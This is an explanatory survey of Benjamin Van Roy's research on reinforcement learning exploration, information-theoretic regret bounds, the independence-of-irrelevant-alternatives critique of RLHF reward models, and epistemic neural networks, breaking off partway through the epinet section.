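# Benjamin Van Roy on exploration, human feedback and AI alignment

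## Van Roy's career and his theory of exploration, from the 1990s to 2023

Benjamin Van Roy is a professor at Stanford University who works on reinforcement learning and, more recently, on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue people's actual goals. He earned his degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where John Tsitsiklis advised his doctorate, and joined the Stanford faculty in 1998. He also co-founded the company Enuvis, was an early member of a trading team at Morgan Stanley, and founded the Efficient Agent Team, the first US research team of the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). Google products use that team's technology to adapt language models to human feedback, according to his Stanford homepage, *Benjamin Van Roy*. It is unclear whether he still leads the team. The Alignment Journal, a new journal for mainly theoretical work on alignment,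 introduced him in 2026 as the team's "founder and lead". As of November 2026, he writes about the team in the past tense on his homepage but does not mention leaving it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. An agent, such as a program playing a game or a website choosing which advertisement to show, is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The value of a state is the reward that the agent can expect from that state onward, so a state with little immediate reward can still have high value, like an evening of revision before an exam. Regret is the total reward that an agent loses by not choosing the best action from the start.

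An agent about to flip a coin of unknown bias is uncertain for two reasons. It does not know the bias, which it could learn about from further flips. This is called epistemic uncertainty. Even if it knew the bias exactly, it could not predict the next flip, and no amount of data would reduce this remaining uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. Only epistemic uncertainty is worth giving up reward to reduce, and most of Van Roy's work on exploration is based on this idea.

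Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its responses. Developers usually use those choices to train a reward model that scores responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well.

### Learning values from experience

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, estimates values by comparing each prediction with the next one. Suppose an agent values its current state at 10, then receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state it values at 12. If reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay (a discount factor $\alpha$ of 0.9), the first state should have been valued at $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$. The gap of 1.8 is the temporal difference, and the algorithm raises its estimate for the first state by a fraction of that gap. The agent can keep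 a table of values if there are only a few states, but it needs a formula if there are billions. The simplest formula is linear. It represents the value of state $i$ as a weighted sum of features, $\sum_k r_k \phi_k(i)$, and the agent learns by adjusting the weights $r_k$.

Earlier proofs that the weights settle down covered special cases or weak forms of convergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved convergence with probability one for linear approximation in general, provided that the agent learns from states as the process actually visits them. (There are technical conditions too: no feature may be a combination of the others, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate.) They also bounded the error that remains. In the notation of the conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with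 Function Approximation*, the bound is

$$\|\Phi r^* - J^*\|_D \;\le\; \frac{1-\lambda\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\|\Pi J^* - J^*\|_D .$$

Here $J^*$ is the true value function, $\Phi r^*$ the approximation the algorithm converges to, and $\Pi J^*$ the best approximation the chosen features allow. The norm $\|\cdot\|_D$ weights the error in each state by how often the process visits it. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the algorithm corrects its earlier predictions. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the error is at most ten times the smallest possible when $\lambda = 0$, and equals the smallest possible when $\lambda = 1$. The bound is therefore tighter for larger $\lambda$, although experiments going back to Sutton had often found faster learning with smaller values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy did not resolve this discrepancy.

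The proof works because each update brings the estimate closer to the truth on average, and fitting the result to the features does not undo the gain, as long as both steps weight errors in the same way. If the agent takes its states from some other distribution, the fit can magnify errors faster than the update shrinks them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any such distribution, there is a process and a set of features on which the algorithm diverges. As a warning, they also contrived a nonlinear approximator that diverges even when the sampling is right. It was not yet known whether ordinary neural networks could fail in the same way.

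Van Roy later worked with Daniela Pucci de Farias on using linear programming to approximate values, but his main subject became how an agent should behave while it is still learning, when its decisions determine what data it gets. The 1997 theorem does not address this question because it assumes that the agent's behaviour is fixed.

### Exploration over many steps

Most RL systems explore by dithering, which means the agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. In *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), Osband, Van Roy and Wen used a chain of $N$ states to show how badly dithering can perform. The agent starts each episode at the left end and has $N-1$ steps, in each of which it can try to move left or right. A move to the right succeeds with probability $1-1/N$ and otherwise takes the agent left. The agent receives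 a reward of 1 in the far-right state and 0 everywhere else.

Until the agent has reached that state once, all its value estimates are zero, so it picks actions at random. To reach the state, it must choose "right" $N-1$ times in a row and every move must succeed, so the chance in any one episode is $2^{-(N-1)}(1-1/N)^{N-1}$. With 20 states, that is about one success in 1.4 million episodes, and each additional state roughly doubles the expected number of episodes. Better features don't help, because the agent has not yet seen any reward to generalise from.

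Van Roy and his colleagues randomised over hypotheses about how the world works instead of over actions. William Thompson proposed this idea in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments while a medical trial was still running. A Thompson sampler begins with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. In each round it draws one hypothesis according to the current probabilities, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, observes the outcome, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It therefore takes each action with the same probability that it assigns to that action being the best.

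*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives a small problem that illustrates these steps. The agent knows that the first action yields a reward of 1 half of the time. The second yields a reward of 1 either three quarters or one quarter of the time, and the agent doesn't know which. Suppose it gives the higher rate a probability of 20%. An agent that maximised expected reward would compare 0.5 with 0.35, choose the first action, learn nothing from it, and keep choosing it forever. A Thompson sampler chooses the second action 20% of the time. If that action yields a reward, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher rate to 43%, and the sampler then chooses the action 43% of the time. If it yields no reward, both figures fall to 8%.

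On the chain, a new draw at every step would lead to more aimless wandering, so the agent has to keep one draw for a whole episode. Osband, Van Roy and Wen's algorithm, randomized least-squares value iteration, does this with value functions. It works backwards from the last step of an episode to the first. At each step it fits a regression to data from past episodes, using the features to predict the reward plus the best value at the next state. The regression gives a Gaussian distribution over the weights, and the algorithm draws one set of weights from it. The agent then treats the resulting value function as true until the episode ends. Where data are scarce, the distribution is wide, so some draws put a high value on the unvisited end of the chain, and in those episodes the agent heads for it consistently.

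Osband and colleagues proved that when the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, its expected regret over $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. This bound is polynomial in all four quantities. The proof relies on the random noise being wide enough that the sampled values tend to be too high, which leads the agent to try actions it has neglected.

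Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, made the problem harder by adding a penalty on the way to the reward. A diver starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right, without knowing at first which control does which in any cell. Every move to the right along the diagonal carries a penalty of $0.01/N$. A chest in the bottom right corner holds, with equal odds, a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth $-1$. A greedy agent never goes there, because the chest is worth nothing on average and the moves toward it are penalized. An agent that values only what it will learn from its next step generally doesn't go there either, because once it knows the controls in the first cell, moving right brings a penalty and no immediate information. Dithering takes about $2^N$ episodes, or some $10^{15}$ for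 a 50 by 50 grid. An agent that samples value functions acts as if the chest holds treasure in half of its episodes, on average. In those episodes it moves right wherever it knows how, and each time it learns the controls of at least one more cell on the diagonal. It can expect to learn the best policy within $2N$ episodes, or 100 for the same grid. Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for accepting losses now to get information that is available only several steps later.

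For neural networks the evidence is experimental. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) adapted the idea to the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The adapted network has several output "heads" on a shared body, each with its own random starting weights and value estimates. At the start of each episode the agent picks one head at random and follows it to the end. On chains of increasing length, only this method kept learning in reasonable time. Variants that switched heads at every step or combined the heads' outputs did not. On 49 Atari games, with ten heads, it reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than ordinary DQN, though its peak performance was about the same.

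The Atari result is weaker evidence for deep exploration than the chain results. Osband and colleagues point out that many Atari games give small rewards along the right path, so dithering does tolerably well. A statistical bootstrap trains each head on a different random sample of the data, but performance hardly depended on how much data the heads shared, so on Atari all ten trained on everything. The heads differed largely because of their random starting points, which Osband and colleagues concede will not be enough in every problem. Epistemic neural networks, which represent uncertainty more directly, came later, as Van Roy recounts in *Benjamin Van Roy*, an overview of his research.

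### What a bit of information costs

A separate line of work explains why acting on random draws costs so little. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, studied problems in which actions have no delayed consequences (bandit problems are the best-known case) and compared the regret of each round with what the agent learns in that round. Their measure is the information ratio,

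$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_t[R(Y_{t,A^*}) - R(Y_{t,A_t})]\big)^2}{I_t\big(A^*;(A_t, Y_{t,A_t})\big)} .$$

$A^*$ is the best action, which is unknown to the agent, and $A_t$ is the action it takes in round $t$. $Y_{t,a}$ is the outcome of action $a$, and $R$ turns outcomes into rewards. $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the expectation under the agent's current beliefs, so the numerator is the square of the regret it expects in this round. The denominator is the mutual information between the best action and what the agent does and sees, which is how much the agent expects its uncertainty about $A^*$ to fall. A small ratio means that the agent has large regret only in rounds where it also learns a lot.

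The total amount there is to learn is finite. It is the entropy $H(A^*)$ of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best, which is zero if the agent is certain and $\ln K$ if $K$ actions are equally likely. If the ratio never exceeds some number $\bar\Gamma$, then over $T$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, H(A^*)\, T}.$$

The proof is short. By definition, the expected regret in round $t$ is $\sqrt{\Gamma_t I_t}$, where $I_t$ is the denominator above. Summing over the rounds and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the total expected regret is at most the square root of the product of $\bar\Gamma T$ and the total information gained about $A^*$. That information cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty about it.

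Russo and Van Roy then bound $\bar\Gamma$ for particular problems. For rewards that vary by at most 1, they show that under Thompson sampling it is at most half the number of actions. If rewards are linear in $d$ features, it is at most $d/2$ however many actions there are, because trying one action gives information about others. If every round reveals the rewards all the actions would have given, it is at most 1/2. With ten actions, all equally likely to be best, and 10,000 rounds, the general bound is $\sqrt{5 \times 2.30 \times 10{,}000} \approx 339$, or about 0.03 per round. If the agent starts out 90% sure that one action is best and divides the remaining probability equally among the other nine, the entropy drops to 0.54 and the bound to about 165. Russo and Van Roy believed these were the first regret bounds for any algorithm that depend on how unsure the agent is about which action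 is best. An earlier bound of theirs, in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), uses the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the results of earlier actions never determine the reward of the next.

These bounds are averages over the agent's prior, so they guarantee little for an agent whose prior is badly wrong. They also loosen as the number of possible answers grows, because identifying one among millions takes a lot of information. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) addresses this by letting the agent learn only an approximate version of the truth, which takes far less information and still keeps regret low. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that such theory limits how much Thompson sampling can lose but does not identify what it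 optimises or how it balances exploration and exploitation.

If the ratio is what matters, an agent could minimise it directly. That is information-directed sampling (IDS), which Russo and Van Roy proposed in the same year. In each round the agent chooses the probabilities $\pi$ with which it will take each action so as to minimise

$$\Psi_t(\pi) = \frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta_t(\pi)$ is the expected regret of the round and $g_t(\pi)$ the expected information gain about the best action. Since IDS by construction has a ratio no higher than that of Thompson sampling, every bound above holds for it too.

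The two methods differ when an action is worth taking only for what it reveals. In Russo and Van Roy's example, exactly one of $K$ candidate actions, number $\theta$, gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. Each is equally likely to be the winner. Another action, number 0, gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$. This is at most 0.5, so action 0 is never the best choice, but its reward reveals $\theta$. For example, a reward of 0.125 means that the winner is number 4.

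A Thompson sampler takes an action only if it is the best under some hypothesis. Action 0 never is, so the sampler tries the candidates one at a time. It fails 4.5 times on average before it finds the winner among ten candidates, and about 500 times among a thousand. With ten candidates, action 0 has an expected regret of 0.854 and resolves all the uncertainty, $\ln 10 = 2.30$, so its IDS ratio is $0.854^2/2.30 = 0.32$. Any single candidate has an expected regret of 0.9 and an expected information gain of 0.325, for a ratio of 2.49. IDS takes action 0 in the first round because its ratio is lower, and takes the winner in every round after that. Its total regret stays below 1 however large $K$ is.

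This example makes IDS look slightly better than it is. With four or more candidates, action 0 also has the highest expected reward in the first round (0.146 against 0.1 when there are ten), so a greedy agent would find the answer just as fast. Another of Russo and Van Roy's examples does not have this problem. One of $d$ components is the right one, and the agent can bet on any set of them. If the set contains the right component, the agent earns a reward divided by the number of components in the set; otherwise it earns nothing. All bets on components that haven't been ruled out have the same expected reward, so they differ only in how much information they provide. Thompson sampling tests one component at a time and may need $d$ rounds. IDS bets on half of the remaining components each time and needs $\log_2 d$ rounds. With 1,024 components, IDS needs 10 rounds, while Thompson sampling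 may need up to 1,024.

$g_t$ counts only information about the best action. This matters because an agent that tried to learn everything about a customer's tastes would keep offering poor selections to learn the ranking of the lesser products, even when it already knew that showing the whole catalogue was best. In simulations, Russo and Van Roy found that IDS beat Thompson sampling even on standard bandit problems, where theorists already knew that Thompson sampling was close to optimal in the long run. Thompson sampling needs only one draw from the agent's beliefs, whereas IDS needs an estimate of the information gain from every action, which can take a lot of computation when there are many actions or the beliefs are complicated. IDS also looks only one round ahead, because nobody can solve the full planning problem at scale.

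### Limits on information and computation

Much of Van Roy's later theory concerns agents that cannot learn everything worth knowing. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), which he co-wrote, extended the information ratio to the design of RL agents more generally and found that IDS often incurs less regret than Thompson sampling, sometimes dramatically less. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) had already adapted Thompson sampling to satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough action. Van Roy and Dilip Arumugam later applied rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, to the same goal. They showed that an agent can work out what to learn once its designer has set a single number for the trade-off between information and performance. With Hong Jun Jeon, Van Roy studied scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size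 and its training data, and concluded that for a given computing budget, model size and training data should grow roughly in proportion. They also analyzed in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input, and found that error falls with both the number and the length of training sequences. With Saurabh Kumar, Henrik Marklund and others, Van Roy treated continual learning as RL under a limit on computation, and argued that an agent with this limit can do well while forgetting information it will not need again.

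## The 2023 critique of RLHF's choice models

The agents in Van Roy's theory of exploration can observe their rewards. In RLHF, developers have to infer the reward from people's choices, so they need a model of how people choose. They usually use the logit choice model. When people see a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of responses, this model gives the probability that a random person picks response $y$ as

$$P(y \mid \mathcal{Y}) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{r(y')}},$$

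where $r(y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to $y$. With two responses this is the Bradley–Terry model, and only the difference between the scores matters: a response that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which Van Roy co-wrote and first appeared in 2023, argued that this model is wrong for choices between texts, and that the error can make RLHF favour responses that most people like less. The logit formula holds if each person's liking for a response is a common score plus a personal deviation that follows a Gumbel distribution and is independent across responses. The independence assumption fails for similar responses, because someone who especially likes an answer will usually like a paraphrase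 of it too.

The formula implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not change when other options are added. Formally, for any responses $x$ and $x'$ and any sets $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{X}'$ that contain them both,

$$\frac{P(x \mid \mathcal{X})}{P(x' \mid \mathcal{X})} = \frac{P(x \mid \mathcal{X}')}{P(x' \mid \mathcal{X}')}.$$

In the logit model both sides equal $e^{r(x)-r(x')}$, whatever else is in the sets.

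Suppose a language model guesses people's favourite pets, and half the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", they split evenly, so the two words get equal scores. If "feline" is added with the same score, the logit model predicts that each word gets a third of the choices. "Dog" drops from a half to a third just because cat lovers have a second word to pick. In reality, dog lovers would keep choosing "dog" and cat lovers would divide between their two words, for shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The odds of "dog" over "cat" would double, which IIA rules out. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the economist Gerard Debreu, who raised it in 1960, and retells it with red and blue buses. The problem matters more for text than for buses because almost any response has many near-equivalents.

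### How a majority can lose

To illustrate the harm, Xu and colleagues used a population in which 60% of people like only type 1 responses and 40% like only type 2. People get nothing from the type they don't like and are indifferent between responses of the type they do like.

Suppose everyone sees the same three responses, two of type 1 and one of type 2. The 60% who prefer type 1 split evenly between its two responses, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The logit model can match these shares exactly, but only if the type 2 response scores higher by $\ln(0.4/0.3) = \ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$. A language model trained to maximise the score will then produce type 2 responses, which most people don't want. If people instead see one response of each type, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and type 1 scores higher by $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.41$.

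In practice the base language model generates the options, so the mix varies from query to query. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that the base model produces a type 1 response, $n$ the number of responses per query, and $p$ the share of people who like type 1. Proposition 4 of the paper states that with three or more responses per query, the fine-tuned model's probability of producing type 1 goes to zero as the data grow if

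$$p < F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}.$$

$F$ is the average share of type 1 responses in the queries that contain both types. If the two types had equal scores, the logit model would predict that people choose type 1 in a fraction $F$ of these queries. When they choose it less often than that, the fitted model must give type 1 a lower score than the other type, even if people choose type 1 most of the time.

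For pairs, $F$ is 1/2 whatever the base model does, since a mixed pair always has one response of each type. Any majority for type 1 therefore puts it ahead. For triples, the formula simplifies to $(1+\zeta)/3$. When $\zeta = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.6 for triples and about 0.66 for sets of four, and it approaches 0.8 as the sets get larger. For these larger sets the threshold also rises with $\zeta$, so the problem is worse when the base model is already good at producing what most people like. With $\zeta = 0.95$ and sets of four, type 1 loses even if 70% of people prefer it.

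Xu and colleagues also ran simulations with $p = 0.6$ and $\zeta = 0.8$. Models trained on enough pairs almost always produced type 1 responses, while those trained on larger sets almost always produced type 2. At these settings, the proposition covers sets of four but not triples, which are exactly at the threshold. A small gap in the scores is enough to cause these results because, in their setup, the penalty for departing from the base model matters less as the data grow, so the model ends up producing whichever type scores higher.

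Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no separate reward model, but this does not help. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for departing from the base model $\pi_0$, the best policy $\pi$ has a known form, from which one can read the reward back off: it is $\beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DPO substitutes this expression into the logit formula and trains the language model on people's choices directly. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

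$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Xu and colleagues proved that DPO and the two-step method arrive at the same policy, so DPO fails below the same threshold $F$.

### Inclusive learning and long answers

They also criticised a method of their own, inclusive learning, which Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) had proposed in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*. Inclusive learning is meant to make a model produce each kind of response as often as people prefer it. Standard RLHF instead aims for the response with the highest score, so with enough training a model gives the majority's favourite nearly every time. In inclusive learning, the language model acts as its own reward model, and the reward of a response is the logarithm of the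 probability that the model produces it. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that people choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\pi(y)/(\pi(y)+\pi(y'))$. Training fits these predictions to the choices people make, with no further reinforcement learning step.

They tried this on a toy problem with two possible responses, the tokens −1 and 1. Two thirds of people preferred −1, and the pretrained model produced it 77% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model produce −1 almost always. A stronger penalty for departing from the pretrained model only kept the rate near 77%. Inclusive learning reached the correct rate of two thirds.

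Each opinion in that test had exactly one wording. Suppose instead that there are 10 equally likely type 1 responses and $m$ equally likely type 2 responses, and that people again prefer type 1 by 60 to 40. Even with nothing but pairs, training makes each type 1 response 1.5 times as probable as each type 2 response. The total probability of type 1 is therefore

$$\frac{10 \times 1.5}{10 \times 1.5 + m} = \frac{15}{15+m}.$$

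This is 0.6, as intended, when $m = 10$, but it falls to 0.13 when $m = 100$, although nobody's preferences have changed. Xu and colleagues proved that it goes to zero as $m$ grows, and that the same happens with sequence likelihood calibration, a related method that trains a model to make preferred responses more probable than rejected ones by some margin. DPO avoids this failure when it learns from pairs, because it compares each response's probability with the base model's, so the number of wordings cancels out.

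Xu and colleagues predicted that inclusive learning would favour long answers in real language models. If 60% of people prefer an idea that takes about ten words to express and 40% prefer one that takes about a thousand, the model would mostly give the long answer, because there are vastly more ways to write it. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it on a language model.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

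The researchers tested the failure that arises with larger choice sets on a real reward model. The only prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer it briefly, while GPT-4 added some background. GPT-4 also stood in for the human annotators. The researchers told it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer in 30% of cases, and as someone who wanted to learn more about the question in the other 70%. It picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, however many responses it had to choose from.

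The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query had one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4 in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second. They trained reward models based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The reward model trained on two responses per query predicted about 70% of the choices correctly, the same accuracy as always picking GPT-4's response. With four responses per query, accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing, because the reward model tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher.

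The theory predicts this result. GPT-4 wrote three quarters of the responses in the sets of four but won only about 70% of the choices, so the fit lowered its score. By the same reasoning, the scores would have come out in the right order if GPT-4 had won 80% of the choices. Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results, but they report only this one.

Their explanation of the result contains a slip. They consider an annotator who picks the concise response over a single informative one with probability 2/5, and say that under IIA, raising the number of informative responses to three would increase that probability to 2/3. It would instead fall to $2/(2+3+3+3) = 2/11$, because the odds of the concise response against each informative one are 2 to 3. The figure of 2/3 applies to a different case, in which the annotator chooses from a set of four and picks the concise response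 with probability 2/5 and each informative response with probability 1/5. A logit model fitted to those choices will infer that the concise response beats any one informative response 2/3 of the time. The experiment demonstrates this mistaken inference, so the slip does not affect the paper's conclusion.

### Do pairs solve the problem?

Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced when annotators choose between pairs of responses, as they do in most RLHF and in the exploration system that Van Roy's team described in 2026. Their paper is mainly a warning to anyone who wants to collect richer feedback or change the algorithm. Some feedback naturally involves more than two options, for example when a customer service agent picks one of several suggested replies. The two-taste population is also greatly simplified. Real annotators have many tastes and are rarely completely indifferent,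 and Van Roy's group later argued that annotators' choices can depend on the rewards they expect in future.

Xu and colleagues left the design of better algorithms to others. They suggested only one stopgap, which was to convert each choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices, and they cautioned that this might have flaws of its own. It works when annotators rank all the responses but fails when they only name their favourite. In the example with shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, each favourite is recorded as having beaten both of the other responses. Per annotator, type 1 then beats type 2 an average of 0.6 times and loses to it 0.8 times, so the fitted gap is still $\ln(4/3)$ in favour of type 2. If annotators instead rank all three responses, everyone who likes type 1 puts both type 1 responses above the type 2 response. The averages become 1.2 and 0.8, and type 1 scores higher.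 In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that developers often do convert rankings into pairs.

Pairwise comparisons, however, can hide similarities between options. In the pet example, every pair of words splits 50–50, just as it would if the three words named three unrelated and equally popular animals. Only a three-way choice reveals that "cat" and "feline" compete for the same people. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved a general version of this for the correlated probit model, which drops IIA by letting a person's likings for different options rise and fall together. They showed that no amount of pairwise data can identify these correlations, but that best-of-three choices, the kind of data that misleads a logit model, can.

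So far the practical gains look small. On real ratings and rankings of films, jokes and sushi, the correlated model trained on three-way choices predicted people's preferences at best about two percentage points better than the logit model. It did handle variety more sensibly. The best two-item sushi menu was two kinds of tuna according to the logit model, and tuna and sea urchin according to the correlated model.

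*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) instead modifies DPO by letting the strength of preferences vary according to a learned distribution. This improved overall performance by 11.2 points on one small language model. But the method still learns from pairs, and it varies only how sharply people distinguish between two responses. It can't represent that two responses are near-substitutes, so it only partly addresses the objection.

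### Two meanings of IIA

Social choice theorists, who study voting and other ways of combining preferences, also criticise RLHF over IIA. They mean something different by it than Van Roy's group does, and RLHF can have both problems at once. Van Roy's group objects that the fitted model assumes people's choices satisfy IIA, when they do not. Social choice theorists want the collective outcome to satisfy IIA, meaning that whether a group ranks $a$ above $b$ should depend only on how its members rank $a$ against $b$.

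*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. If the only options are red and blue, blue wins three to two. Adding green changes nobody's preference between red and blue, but red now wins seven pairwise comparisons (two against blue and five against green), while blue wins six. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these comparisons scores red highest.

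This happens because, when all pairs are equally common and each response can have its own score, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their average win rate, which is equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score matches ranking by actual win rate. Pairs are therefore safe in the two-taste population but not in general. Red is defensible as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last. It is harder to defend an outcome that depends on whether the dataset includes green, especially since everyone ranks green just below red, like a slightly worse paraphrase.

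Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries instead. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses. If one response is drawn from it and another from any other distribution, on average at least as many people prefer the first as prefer the second. Blue beats each of the other colours by three to two, so the lottery always picks blue, whether or not green is an option. If preferences form a cycle, with red beating green, green beating blue and blue beating red by equal margins, it picks each colour a third of the time. Developers can approximate such a lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer to those of any rival version of the model.

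In an experiment with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 2,048 simulated comparisons, the model trained with ordinary RLHF switched from blue to red when green was added as an option. The model trained toward a maximal lottery stayed with blue. This demonstrates the theory cleanly, but on a task with only three possible answers. Maximal lotteries do not fully deal with paraphrases either. Halpern and colleagues point out that exact duplicates leave the lottery unchanged, but near-duplicates can alter it, however close they are.

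In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicate responses, even with plentiful pairwise data. They cite *RLHF and IIA* as addressing the same concern, but note that its results are mainly about two-taste populations and three-way comparisons. They propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. A response and its near-copy then split roughly the weight the original had alone, and the other weights barely change.

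Procaccia and colleagues tried this on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o mini both to write the descriptions and to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest standard reward from romance to art, while the weighted rewards stayed about the same. They say the experiment does not show how common the problem is in practice. Their method also needs a measure of how similar two texts are, and its guarantee depends on the quality of that measure.

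Real reward models also cannot give every response its own score. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. They prove that a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons can score a response above another that is better on every principle. This can happen even with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width above one. For linear reward models, they show that the failure disappears under idealised conditions in which the comparisons evenly cover all the directions in which responses can differ. They suggest that developers could keep the usual training method and choose more carefully which comparisons to collect.

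## Exploration for language models, 2021 to 2026

Choosing which comparisons to collect is an exploration problem. Every human choice costs money, so a developer wants the choices that will improve the reward model most. To find them, the developer needs to know where more data would change the scores, and an ordinary neural network doesn't provide this information. If it predicts that people will pick one response over another half the time, people may be evenly split, or the network may have had too little data to tell.

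### Epistemic neural networks

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate the difference with two coins. One is fair, and the agent knows it. The other always lands the same way up, but the agent doesn't know which way and considers both equally likely. For a single flip, the agent should predict heads with 50% probability for either coin. For two flips, its predictions should differ:

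| | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Coin of unknown bias | 50% | 0% | 50% |

After one flip of the unknown coin, the agent knows how all later flips will land, while a flip of the fair coin gives it no information about the next. Joint predictions, which cover several outcomes at once, therefore reveal epistemic uncertainty, and single predictions do not. Single-flip predictions give the agent no reason to try the unknown coin, but if it has ten flips and wants as many heads as possible, it should start with that coin, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair one. This yields 7.25 heads on average, against 5 for the fair coin alone.

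Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, produced joint predictions by giving a network a second input, the epistemic index $z$, which the system draws at random from a fixed distribution $P_Z$. Each value of $z$ makes the network behave like one plausible hypothesis. If the output for an input $x$ changes with $z$, the network is unsure in a way that more data could resolve. The joint prediction for $\tau$ outcomes is

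$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \int_z P_Z(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\hat P(y_t \mid x_t, z).$$

The outcomes are linked because they all share the same $z$. For the unknown coin, $z$ could be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, with heads certain in one case and tails in the other. Averaging over $z$ gives a 50% chance of heads on one flip, and also a 50% chance of two heads in a row. Osband and colleagues proved that accurate joint predictions guarantee nearly optimal decisions, whereas a network can predict single outcomes almost perfectly and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

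The simplest epistemic neural network is an ensemble, in which $z$ picks one of several separately trained networks. Van Roy had already used this idea in ensemble sampling (2017), and in 2020 he and his colleagues developed hypermodels, in which one network generates the weights of another. But an ensemble of large models is expensive. Osband and colleagues' alternative was the epinet, a small network that developers can attach to an existing one:

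$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^P(\phi(x), z).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the existing network's output and $\phi(x)$ is a set of its internal features, such as the last hidden layer. The prior network $\sigma^P$ has fixed random weights, so before training the output varies with $z$ at every input. Training adjusts $\sigma^L$ so that the total fits the data for every $z$, which cancels the variation near inputs that the data cover but leaves it elsewhere.

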